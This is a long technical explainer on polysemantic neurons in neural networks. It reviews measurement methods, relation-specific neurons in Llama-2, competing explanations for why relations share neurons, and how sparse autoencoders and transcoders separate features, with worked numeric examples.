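Longer formulas can correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", but the search showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The neuron's IoU rose from 0.05 with the single concept to 0.17 with a formula of ten concepts.

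Real scores are much lower than those in the table. The average was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. The scores are low partly because of the threshold. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the neuron is active on only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel belongs to the concept.

When scores are this low, a weak association is enough to add a concept to a formula. If a formula has an IoU of 0.06, adding a separate concept with OR raises the IoU if the neuron is active on more than about 6% of that concept's pixels. This is far above the neuron's overall rate of 0.5%, but the neuron may still be inactive on the other 94%. A formula with ten concepts therefore doesn't mean that the neuron reliably detects ten things.

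### From 31% to 85%

Mu and Andreas then picked 128 neurons at random and judged by hand whether the concepts in each formula belonged together.

| What the concepts had in common | Neurons |
|---|---|
| A visual pattern, and the words are related too | 50 |
| A visual pattern, but the words are not obviously related | 28 |
| A narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 |
| At least some concepts were unrelated | 40 |

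The 40 neurons in the last row, 31% of the sample of 128, were classified as polysemantic. The other 88, or 69%, had learned some meaningful combination. The 95% interval for the polysemantic share is about 23% to 39%.

The count of polysemantic neurons depends heavily on how the judge interprets the 28 neurons in the second row. The images showed that one of them detects vertical rails. The dataset has no label for these, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random list. If Mu and Andreas had judged by the words alone, they might have classed 68 of the 128 neurons (53%) as polysemantic.

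Some methods examine only a neuron's strongest responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero outputs into five ranges and searched for a formula of up to three concepts to describe each range. They counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five ranges were related. By this test, about 85% of 128 neurons were polysemantic. One of them responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

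A stricter test would produce a higher figure even if weaker outputs were no more mixed than strong ones. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons would fail the test in at least one range. A real neuron's ranges are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that the two percentages need not conflict.

It is also doubtful whether weak outputs mean anything. In the lowest output range, La Rosa and colleagues mostly found formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which they also found in untrained networks. They call such ranges unspecialised. The lowest range was unspecialised in 93% of neurons and the next in 37%, but the top three were unspecialised in hardly any. They describe their judgements of polysemanticity as subjective and the percentages as only a rough indication.

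### A model that compares sentences

Mu and Andreas also applied their search to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts were simple properties of a pair, such as whether either sentence contains a certain common word or how many words the two share. They counted a neuron as active if its output was above zero.

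Many neurons followed crude rules. One responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly gave that answer.

In the image model, predictions tended to be more accurate when a neuron with a well-fitting formula was active (a correlation of 0.31). In the language model they tended to be less accurate (−0.60), presumably because a rule about a few words is too simple for the task. A neuron that is easy to describe therefore does not necessarily help the model.

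Another neuron responded to "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping" in the second sentence. These are different activities, but in the training data all three often appear when the second sentence contradicts the first. Whether the neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether we judge by what the words mean or by how the model uses them.

### Counts in larger language models

Geva and colleagues (2020) found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the outputs of only a few neurons. They found that several Pythia models had many polysemantic neurons, but that small combinations of such neurons could identify a concept cleanly.

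In the same year, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. The other neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic, since a neuron may follow a single pattern that is hard to put into words, or no clear pattern at all.

Newer methods look for several patterns from the start. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 passages that strongly activate a neuron, converts them to vectors with an embedding model, and groups them into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster. The less similar the five descriptions are on average, the more polysemantic the neuron is considered. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had labelled possibly monosemantic responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

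PRISM always uses five clusters, so its scores measure how varied a neuron's patterns are rather than how many it has. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, the scores did not consistently rise or fall with depth. They agreed well with human ratings, but those ratings covered only six cases and came from one of the paper's authors.

In *NeuronScope*, GPT-4o describes what a neuron's most activating passages have in common and splits the descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates at the start of a comment". An algorithm then groups similar conditions, and the number of groups is the neuron's count. To test the descriptions, another model uses them to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

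| Model | Groups per neuron (averages for four layers) | Correlation of predicted and actual activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well respond to more things than the rest. They are also based on groups of descriptions, not groups of passages, so a wordier or more speculative description can increase the count. This may partly explain Llama's high figures, since its descriptions predict activity least well.

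One Llama neuron has six supposed meanings, including unfinished code, faulty code, the symbol "#" in Python comments and the start of a comment line. Nearly all of them concern programming, so someone else might reasonably count only one or two.

Ambiguous words can inflate counts too. If a neuron responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers, it may just detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences that use the same ambiguous word in different senses with pairs that express the same sense in different words. In all nine models they tested, including Llama-2-13B, neuron activity was more similar when the sentences shared the word. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

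Ait Hou and Hwa then examined pairs of inputs that activate the same neuron, using neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic. About 57% of the pairs shared a word form. All the inputs contained ambiguous words, so the share in ordinary text may be quite different. With a corrected score for GPT-2, only about 10% of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged, though they regard this as a lower bound. Shared word forms are therefore a source of error, but there's no evidence yet that they account for most polysemanticity.

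### What makes two concepts unrelated

All these counts need a rule for deciding when two concepts are different enough. Human judgement is the most flexible rule, and it let Mu and Andreas recognise vertical rails without a label. But people can only recognise concepts they already have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes polysemantic neurons as responding to concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective", and notes that researchers have hardly explored concepts that are important to how a model works but don't match human categories.

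Distances between embeddings give a repeatable way to decide whether two concepts are different. However, the distances depend on the embedding model and the wording of the descriptions, and someone still has to choose how far apart the concepts must be.

A polysemanticity score can also easily measure something else. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores neurons in an image model by multiplying three measures: how clearly a neuron's top image patches form clusters, how well the clusters match the dataset's classes, and how clearly each cluster matches one text label. None of the three requires the clusters to be unrelated, so a neuron for dogs could get a high score because its images fall into two breeds, each with its own class.

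Gupta and Kumar's adjustment for chance also has a problem. To find out how clear the clusters would be without any real structure, they rotate all the embedding vectors together. This leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so the clusters in the comparison data are just as clear as the original ones.

A taxonomy offers a rule that doesn't depend on the neuron's activity or on an embedding model. Ait Hou and Hwa used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy of categories. They measured how close two meanings are with the Wu-Palmer score:

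similarity = 2 × (depth of the closest shared category) / (sum of the depths of the two meanings)

If two meanings in a taxonomy are at depths 6 and 8 and their closest shared category is at depth 3, their similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. Ait Hou and Hwa counted two meanings as different when their similarity was below 0.50, and moving this limit between 0.35 and 0.65 did not change the order of their results. But a taxonomy reflects how its editors see the world, so a cradle and a fire escape may be far apart in a hierarchy of objects even though both have vertical rails.

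The rule for telling concepts apart could come from the model itself. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) assume that two concepts are different if different units in the previous layer activate the neuron. They multiply each incoming weight by the value it receives to get one contribution per unit, then look for clusters in these lists of contributions. This separates concepts without deciding in advance what they mean.

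This rule also has limits because one concept can activate a neuron through different earlier units, as the English and German words for "mother" might. In Llama-2, the rule works better for down_proj neurons than for gate_proj neurons. A down_proj neuron receives its input from hidden units, for which separate contributions make sense. A gate_proj neuron receives its input from the residual stream, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary, so the contributions of single coordinates mean little. For gate_proj neurons, one would have to trace the input back to earlier hidden units and attention heads.

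### Applying the search to relations

Liu and colleagues classify relations as closely or loosely related by their own judgement, without a measure of distance. They call star_constellation and landmark_continent loosely related, and the two have little in common in their types of subject and answer. But they could be close together in a taxonomy with a broad category for things that lie within a region.

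Mu and Andreas's search could help here. The inputs would be prompts instead of pixels, and the concepts would include the 12 relations, the types of subject and answer, and the words in the prompt. Suppose there are 50 prompts per relation, and neuron A is active on 45 prompts about constellations, 40 about continents, 10 about company headquarters and 5 about countries. Neuron B is active on 45 prompts for each of these four relations. Neither neuron is active on any other prompts.

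| Formula | IoU for neuron A | IoU for neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| star_constellation | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| star_constellation OR landmark_continent | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| The answer is a location | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Both neurons respond to almost all prompts about constellations and continents, and might appear on both relations' lists. But "location" describes B well, whereas A responds mainly to the two relations. A could still represent a single feature that nobody has labeled, as with the vertical rails, so a formula with OR doesn't prove polysemanticity.

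The high score for B also does not prove that B represents location. Among these 12 relations, "the answer is a location" covers exactly the same prompts as the four relations joined with OR. Separating the two explanations would require prompts about other locations, such as birthplaces or the courses of rivers. If B responded to those too, the shared concept of location would be the better explanation.

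The prompts would also have to vary in wording. If the templates for musical instruments and sports both contained the word "play", a neuron that detects that word could rank high for both relations. Ait Hou and Hwa's results make this a realistic concern, especially because they found the effect of word forms in one of the two models that Liu and colleagues studied.

The percentages from the image model are weak evidence about relation neurons, because they come from a single layer near the end of a network and from labels that cover a wide range of things in a picture. The 12 relations cover far less, so the number of relation lists that include a neuron is not the number of meanings it has. One could look for its other meanings by collecting the passages of ordinary text that activate it most strongly, as PRISM and NeuronScope do.

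Looking only at a neuron's highest outputs could miss meanings carried by its lowest ones. La Rosa and colleagues also tested an image model, DenseNet161, at a layer where outputs can be negative. Of the five output ranges, the middle one, which contained the outputs near zero, was unspecialised in 95% of neurons, while the lowest and highest were each unspecialised in only 5%. Strongly negative outputs seem to be as informative there as strongly positive ones. The same may be true of Llama-2's up_proj and down_proj neurons, so a search for their meanings should cover both the lowest and highest outputs.

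## Other reasons why one neuron may serve two relations

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature, which is called polysemanticity. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, because a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own can still mix several features in each neuron. Researchers who treat the two terms as synonyms therefore risk taking polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition.

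The difference also affects what one can do about mixed neurons. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and represents 5,000 features in directions at right angles to each other. Rotating the coordinate system would give every feature its own axis, however mixed the neurons look. If the same layer represents 100,000 features, no rotation can do this because there are only 10,000 axes.

Neuron versatility supports superposition even less directly than polysemanticity does, because a neuron on two relations' lists may have only one meaning.

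### One meaning for both relations

Two relations may share a neuron because it represents only what they have in common. Liu and colleagues suggest that the common concept is location for star_constellation and landmark_continent, and immediate parent for person_father and person_mother. Such a neuron would be monosemantic, so there would be no reason to expect a larger model to split it.

If common concepts cause the sharing, related tasks should share more neurons than unrelated ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for tasks from four domains, including language and physics. For each task, the researchers listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how much a neuron contributes to the model's answer. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index (also called IoU), which is the number of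 neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The index averaged between 8.6% and 14.2% for tasks from the same domain, but only between 1% and 4.7% for tasks from different domains. Replacing the values of a task's neurons also lowered accuracy more on tasks from the same domain than on tasks from different domains. Liu and colleagues' lists for person_occupation and person_sport_position have an index of 5.2%, and those for the two parent relations have an index of 52%.

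Relations about locations share many neurons in the 13B Llama-2 model but not in the 7B model, which also fits this explanation. If a shortage of neurons caused this overlap, we would expect more of it in the smaller model. The larger model may have learned a more general concept of location. But then it is unclear why switching off the star_constellation neurons lowers accuracy on landmark_continent in the smaller model too.

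This explanation is weak because it can fit almost anything. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron that Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in an image model. The neuron responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Someone might call it a dial neuron because clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, but the birds don't fit. An ingenious observer could probably find a visual pattern that includes them too. To test the explanation, researchers have to name the concept in advance and predict which new prompts will activate the neuron.

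Relations that seem similar to us may also be represented very differently in the model. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) looked for neurons linked to personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and concluded that traits that tend to go together in people don't necessarily share neurons. Finding that two similar relations share few neurons therefore doesn't refute the idea of common concepts, which makes the idea even harder to test.

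### Parts that many relations need

To answer any of Liu and colleagues' questions, the model has to recognise a question, retrieve what it knows about the subject and produce an answer of the right type. Some neurons may contribute to these steps for many relations. Switching them off would then worsen the model's answers for several relations that have no particular concept in common.

The overlaps between different domains in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* are consistent with such general parts. Two random lists that each contain 0.1% of all neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 0.05%. Even the lowest average between different domains, 1%, is about 20 times as high. Part of the excess may arise because the important neurons for all tasks lie in the same layers, but a common set of general neurons would also produce it.

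More detailed evidence comes from attention heads. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a mistake in which a model repeats an irrelevant word from earlier in the prompt. For example, if a prompt states that the capital of Japan is Tokyo and then asks for the capital of China, the model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". They searched for the 80 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads whose removal best corrects this mistake, separately for each of 19 relations, grouped into four families, and once for a mixture of all 19.

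They measured how far switching off each set of heads restored the model's preference for the right answer. A value of 1 means the distracting sentence no longer has any net effect, and a higher value means the model prefers the right answer more strongly than it did without that sentence.

| Heads switched off (80 in each case) | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found with a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
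| Found with the relation itself | 1.40 |
| Found with the relation's family | 1.31 |
| Found with the family, leaving out heads from the mixed search | 0.96 |
| Rarely found in searches on single relations | 0.08 |

Zheng and Shi conclude that a search on one relation finds a reusable part that serves all relations, plus smaller parts for the relation's family and the relation itself. As evidence, they point out that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also appear in at least one of the 19 searches on a single relation, though about 63 would do so by chance. The average overlap is much stronger evidence, because the set from the mixed search shares an average of 32.8 heads with the set for a single relation, compared with 6.25 expected by chance.

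If neuron lists are similar mixtures, two lists could overlap in a general part that has little to do with either relation. But attention heads differ from feed-forward neurons, and copying a word from the prompt differs from recalling a fact. The model completed ordinary relation prompts almost as well with the shared heads switched off, so recall doesn't seem to depend on them.

Liu and colleagues' scoring also tends to keep fully general neurons off the lists, though such a neuron can still appear on two lists if it is slightly more active on those two relations than on the rest. If the lists contained many important neurons of this kind, switching off one list should damage most relations, but switching off 3,000 neurons had only a small effect on other relations on average.

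A more plausible reason is that some neurons prepare a certain type of answer. Three of the 12 relations have people's names as answers: company_ceo, person_father and person_mother. A neuron that is active on all three and less active on the rest scores about 0.58 for each, which could be enough to put it on all three lists. This might explain why the lists for company_ceo and person_father overlap extensively. If so, switching off such neurons should also make the model worse at other questions with people's names as answers, such as who wrote a novel.

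### Features at an angle to the neurons

A network can represent two features perfectly well in two neurons without giving either feature a neuron of its own. Let x₁ be the strength of a feature for star_constellation and x₂ the strength of one for landmark_continent. The simplest arrangement uses neuron 1 for x₁ and neuron 2 for x₂. If we rotate both features' directions by 45 degrees, the neurons have the values

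h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features. Yet a later layer can still recover each feature exactly:

x₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

x₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The two directions are still at right angles, so one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show why a definition of superposition should refer to the directions of features, not the responses of neurons.

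Deactivation would nevertheless make the neurons look versatile. The table shows the readings for x₁ and x₂, in that order, when one feature has a strength of 0.8 and the other is absent:

| Active feature | Values of the two neurons | Readings, both neurons on | Readings, neuron 1 off | Readings, neuron 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| star_constellation | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and −0.4 |
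| landmark_continent | −0.57 and 0.57 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.4 and 0.4 |

Switching off either neuron halves the reading of both features. With neuron 1 off, the two cases become identical, so the model can no longer distinguish the two relations. A researcher seeing accuracy fall on both relations might conclude that the network had too few neurons, although it had exactly enough.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity in general to this freedom to choose a coordinate system. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a recognisable pattern about as often as those for a real neuron. This fits the view, because we would expect neurons to have clearer patterns if they were the model's natural units. But the result might also mean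 that people are good at finding patterns in any collection of examples.

The usual reply is that the activation function treats the neurons' own axes differently from other directions. If each neuron in our example passes its value through a ReLU, the −0.57 for landmark_continent becomes 0 and both readings come out as 0.4. Without the rotation, no value is negative, so the ReLU loses nothing. This creates pressure during training to align features with neurons, though *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that this doesn't eliminate all polysemantic neurons.

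This pressure is probably weaker in Llama-2. SiLU turns 0.57 into 0.36 and −0.57 into −0.21, so a later layer could still distinguish the two relations. The down_proj neurons have no activation function of their own, so they face no such pressure.

Rotation explains why a neuron responds to several relations, but not why particular relations share so many neurons. If the features of a wide layer pointed in random directions, the neurons with the largest weights for one feature would overlap with those for another about as much as two random sets of neurons from the same layers. The relations person_occupation and person_sport_position share 297 neurons, which is far more than this.

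### Collisions during training

Features can also end up in the same neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and present it as a second origin of polysemantic neurons that can operate alongside superposition. They study networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have its own neuron. However, the random starting weights may favour the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthens this overlap.

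The strengthening requires something that favours sparse activity, such as a penalty on the sum of the neurons' activations. Suppose a feature starts with weights of 0.8 on neuron 1 and 0.6 on neuron 2. The penalty reduces both weights by the same amount, say 0.1. Both must then grow by the same factor to represent the feature at full strength.

| Step | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Ratio |
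|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| After one round | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.48 |

The larger weight keeps gaining until neuron 1 represents the whole feature. If a second feature also starts with its largest weight on neuron 1, it ends up there too.

The two features can stay on the same neuron, as in the toy model, if their weights have opposite signs and they are not active together. If the signs are equal, the network confuses the features, and training tends to move them to different neurons.

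We can estimate how often this would happen. If each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs in the same neuron is

n(n − 1) / (2m)

and about half of these pairs have opposite signs. With 5,000 features and the 11,008 hidden units of one Llama-2-7B layer, this gives about 1,135 pairs, of which about 570 would remain. So hundreds of neurons could be polysemantic in a layer with more than twice as many neurons as features. Doubling the width would halve the number of pairs but not remove them.

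According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues establish the mechanism in simplified settings and also observe it in trained models. The result may depend on how often features occur together. If each feature is active independently of the others, two features that share a neuron are sometimes active at once, and the resulting errors create pressure during training to separate them. It is also unclear whether Llama-2's training favoured sparse activity strongly enough to cause many collisions.

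Chance collisions are a poor explanation for the link between star_constellation and landmark_continent, because the link appears in two models with different starting weights. Like random rotation, they would produce overlaps close to those between random lists. They could put a few of the same neurons on any two lists, but not hundreds.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Black and colleagues note that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Shi and colleagues use the term more specifically, for neurons that respond to combinations of variables. Such mixing can help a network compute, so a neuron may serve two relations because the combination itself is useful.

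Let a be 1 if the subject is a company, and let b be 1 if the answer is a person's name. Otherwise each is 0. Three possible neurons combine the two variables in different ways:

| Relation | a | b | Sum (a + b) | Product (ab) | Exactly one (a + b − 2ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| company_ceo | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| company_hq | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| person_father | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| landmark_country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

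The product neuron responds only to company_ceo, so it looks specific even though it combines two variables. Llama-2's gated layers can compute such a product directly, because each hidden value is a gate value multiplied by an up value. The neuron in the last column responds to company_hq and person_father, which share no concept, since their subjects and their answers are of different types.

Such neurons let a network make distinctions it otherwise couldn't. Suppose a later neuron has to activate for exactly company_hq and person_father, and it can only add a weighted copy of a, a weighted copy of b and a constant. The total must be above a threshold when only a or only b is 1, and below it when both or neither are. The first two totals add up to the weight of a, plus the weight of b, plus twice the constant. The other two add up to the same sum, which can't be both above and below twice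 the threshold, so no weights work. If the product ab is also available, the task becomes easy.

Shi and colleagues describe evidence that brains use such mixing. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex and estimated how many dimensions their joint activity had across the conditions of a task. After they enlarged the population by resampling, the estimate reached its maximum. The estimate stayed below that maximum for a simulated population with the same noise in which each neuron responded to only one variable. A linear readout can separate more combinations when the activity has more dimensions.

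Mixing also has a drawback. Orhan and Ma (2015) found that when a model's neurons average their responses to two stimuli, each stimulus becomes harder to recover separately. In their numerical comparisons, this loss of accuracy was larger than the loss from halving the neurons' responses. So mixing is better suited to tasks that depend on the combination than to tasks that require each part.

These results don't transfer directly to relation neurons. In the brain experiments, every variable has a value on every trial, whereas most features of a text are absent at any given moment. Mixed selectivity also doesn't require more features than dimensions, so evidence for it would not be evidence for superposition.

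It would at least be easy to test for. One could combine two types of subject, companies and people, with two types of answer, names and places. For each neuron, one would then calculate

interaction = (company, name) − (company, place) − (person, name) + (person, place)

where each bracket stands for the neuron's average output on such prompts. For a neuron that responds to only one of the variables, or simply adds the two, the interaction is zero. A large value in either direction would indicate a response to the combination. The test needs a relation such as a person's birthplace, which is not among the 12.

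A model might also represent relations without having a separate feature for each. Four neurons that are either on or off have 16 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 12 relations its own binary code. Each neuron would then be on for several relations but would have no meaning by itself. Networks can in principle store information this way, though the more extreme versions require weights so precise that training is unlikely to find them.

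### Effects of the method and the categories

Some of the sharing may come from the way researchers group facts and compile lists. Hirlimann and colleagues examine this possibility in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. The abstract gives no figures but states conclusions about three assumptions behind the original procedure and one about the relations themselves.

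They conclude that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, so a fixed list length of 3,000 doesn't suit them all. Lists that are too long can overlap simply because of their length. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compares the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that are most active for each class of text in a dataset. The lists for the two classes of a film-review dataset overlap by more than 60%, which the paper takes as a sign of strong polysemanticity. But two random lists of this length would share 30% of their neurons, and a neuron that is very active on all film reviews would be on both.

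Hirlimann and colleagues also find that the results depend on which internal signal is recorded. In Llama-2's gated layers, for example, a neuron's gate value might be 3 for two relations, while its up value is 2 for the first relation and 0 for the second. Its hidden value would then be about 5.7 for the first and 0 for the second. A researcher who records gate values would conclude that both relations share the neuron, while one who records hidden values would conclude that it is specific to the first.

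Their conclusion that relations are entangled structurally, and not just because they share subjects, counts against the explanation that the entanglement is an artefact. However, a common concept, a general component and superposition would all count as structural, so the result doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others.

Hirlimann and colleagues tested whether product_company, one of the benchmark's relations, lacks a strong set of neurons because it covers too many kinds of product. When they limited the relation to cars and their makers (car_company), switching off the corresponding neurons had a substantially stronger effect. They describe this part of their work as preliminary.

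Mixed categories can push specialised neurons down a relation's list and shared ones up, which makes relations look more entangled than they are. Suppose half of the product_company prompts are about cars, and a neuron is active on those prompts and no others. With four negative prompts for every positive one, as in Liu and colleagues' method, the neuron's average precision is 1 for car_company but only about 0.67 for product_company. A neuron that is equally active on all prompts for product_company and one other relation scores about 0.73 for product_company, so it ranks higher despite being less specific.

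Neurons with similar outputs cause another problem. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) identified a few neurons that predict a model's false statements in several datasets. It warns that the selection method may have picked one representative from each group of correlated neurons, so the chosen neurons may not be the ones that matter. Liu and colleagues' method instead scores each neuron separately, so correlated neurons get similar scores and tend to enter a list together. Many of the 297 neurons that person_occupation and person_sport_position share could thus carry the same signal, perhaps a single feature such as "sport".

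Overlap that comes from words in the prompts may vary by layer. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much more similar two sentences are in GPT-2 when they share a word than when they share a meaning. As a fraction of the full range between pairs that share both and pairs that share neither, this difference fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers. Relation neurons lie mostly in the middle layers, where the effect of shared words should be weaker than near the input but is probably still present.

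Ait Hou and Hwa also took GPT-2 neurons that don't distinguish between the senses of a word and replaced each neuron's output with its average value. This hardly affected how well the model predicted sentences with either sense. Neurons that two lists share because of a common word might likewise contribute little to the answers.

Some artefacts understate sharing. Liu and colleagues' ranking tends to leave out the most versatile neurons. *Psychological Concept Neurons* reports a similar limitation of its own method, which also looks for neurons that distinguish one category from all the others.

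### Telling the explanations apart

Shi and colleagues state that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. This is also unknown for the neurons that relations share, and several causes may act at once. Large overlaps, such as those between relations with the same type of subject, are easiest to explain by a common concept, a common type of answer or the method. Superposition, rotation and chance collisions are more plausible for small overlaps between unrelated relations.

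Switching off only the shared neurons would also help to distinguish between the explanations. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) used a suitable design for models that process both images and text. The researchers listed the top 1% of neurons for each of four tasks and sorted them into 15 groups by which lists they were on. Most neurons were on just one list. The researchers also switched off random groups of the same size to check that the effects did not depend only on the number of neurons switched off. Twelve relations would give 4,095 possible groups, so examining the 66 pairs of relations would be more practical.

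Another useful test would be to train the same model several times with different random starting weights. The same relations should share a neuron in every run if the cause is a common concept or a general component, but the pairs should change between runs if the cause is chance collisions. Superposition allows either result, because patterns of co-occurrence in the training text may favour certain pairs.

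| Explanation | Sharing in wider models | Effect of deactivating only the shared neurons | Relations that seldom occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Falls, unless the model uses the extra room for new features | Accuracy falls on both relations | Share more |
| Common concept | Stays, though more neurons may represent the concept | Accuracy falls on both and on other relations that involve the concept | Share if they have the concept in common |
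| General component | Stays | Accuracy falls on many relations, including unrelated ones | Share as much as others |
| Rotated features | Stays | Both relations become weaker or harder to tell apart | Share as much as others |
| Incidental polysemanticity | Falls roughly in proportion to 1/width if the number of features is fixed | Accuracy falls on both relations | Share more, because nothing separates them after a collision |
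| Mixed selectivity | No clear prediction | Accuracy falls where the answer depends on the combination | No clear prediction |
| Method or categories | Depends on list length, prompts and categories, not on width | Little effect, or no more than for other listed neurons | Share as much as others |

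## Separating a shared neuron into features

If two relations share a neuron because of superposition, we should be able to separate them by describing the layer in terms of its feature directions instead of its neurons. When a layer has more features than neurons, no rotation of the coordinate system can separate them all, so researchers train a second, smaller network to find the directions. The two main types of network used for this are sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

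### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's values for one token, x, and rewrites them as a much longer list f in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Researchers call the entries of f latents. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of W_d with a fixed length of 1, and x̂ adds up these directions in proportion to the latents' values. Training needs only the model's activations on ordinary text, without any labels, and minimises the average of

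loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing x. The second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that represented many known features in a few dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to do the reverse, recovering features that are not known in advance.

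### One neuron, two latents

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three relations. The direction for star_constellation is (0.8, 0.6), the one for landmark_continent is (0.8, −0.6), and the one for company_ceo is (−1, 0). Neuron 1 then responds equally to constellations and continents. An autoencoder with one latent for each relation can read them as follows:

f₁ = ReLU(0.625x₁ + 0.833x₂)

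f₂ = ReLU(0.625x₁ − 0.833x₂)

f₃ = ReLU(−x₁)

| Active relation, with strength 2 | Values of the two neurons | Latents | Latents with neuron 1 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| star_constellation | 1.6 and 1.2 | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| landmark_continent | 1.6 and −1.2 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| company_ceo | −2 and 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

Switching off neuron 1 weakens two relations and erases the third. If we switch off the first latent instead, we subtract 2 × (0.8, 0.6) from the neurons' values on a constellation prompt and leave their values on the other prompts unchanged.

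The autoencoder could also rebuild x perfectly with latents that copy the neurons, using one latent for each neuron's positive values and one for its negative values. But the latents' total activity on a constellation prompt would then be 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8 instead of 2. Training finds the directions of the relations only because of the penalty on activity. The method also relies on the relations being rare, so that two are seldom active at once. If constellations and chief executives are both active with strength 2, the neurons have the values −0.4 and 1.2, and the latents are 0.75, 0 and 0.4 instead of 2, 0 and 2.

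The directions also show how strongly each relation uses neuron 1 (0.8, 0.8 and −1), including the negative link that Liu and colleagues' ranking would probably miss.

### How a transcoder works

A transcoder has the same two steps but a different target. It receives the input x of a feed-forward layer and tries to predict the layer's output y:

loss = |y − ŷ|² + λ Σ_i f_i, where ŷ = W_d f + b_d

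A transcoder replaces the layer's hidden values with latents. Each latent detects one pattern in the input and adds one update to the output. If a gate neuron opens for both constellations and continents, a transcoder could have a separate latent for each.

A transcoder describes what the layer computes, whereas an autoencoder only describes the values at one point. However, the transcoder may compute the right output differently from the layer. It also leaves the neurons out of its description, so we would have to compare activity on many prompts to find which latents correspond to a given relation neuron.

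### When the penalty picks the wrong features

The penalty on activity makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of a feature. For a feature with strength 2, the latent value f that minimises (2 − f)² + λf is 2 − λ/2. Some newer designs, such as TopK, avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents instead of penalising their size.

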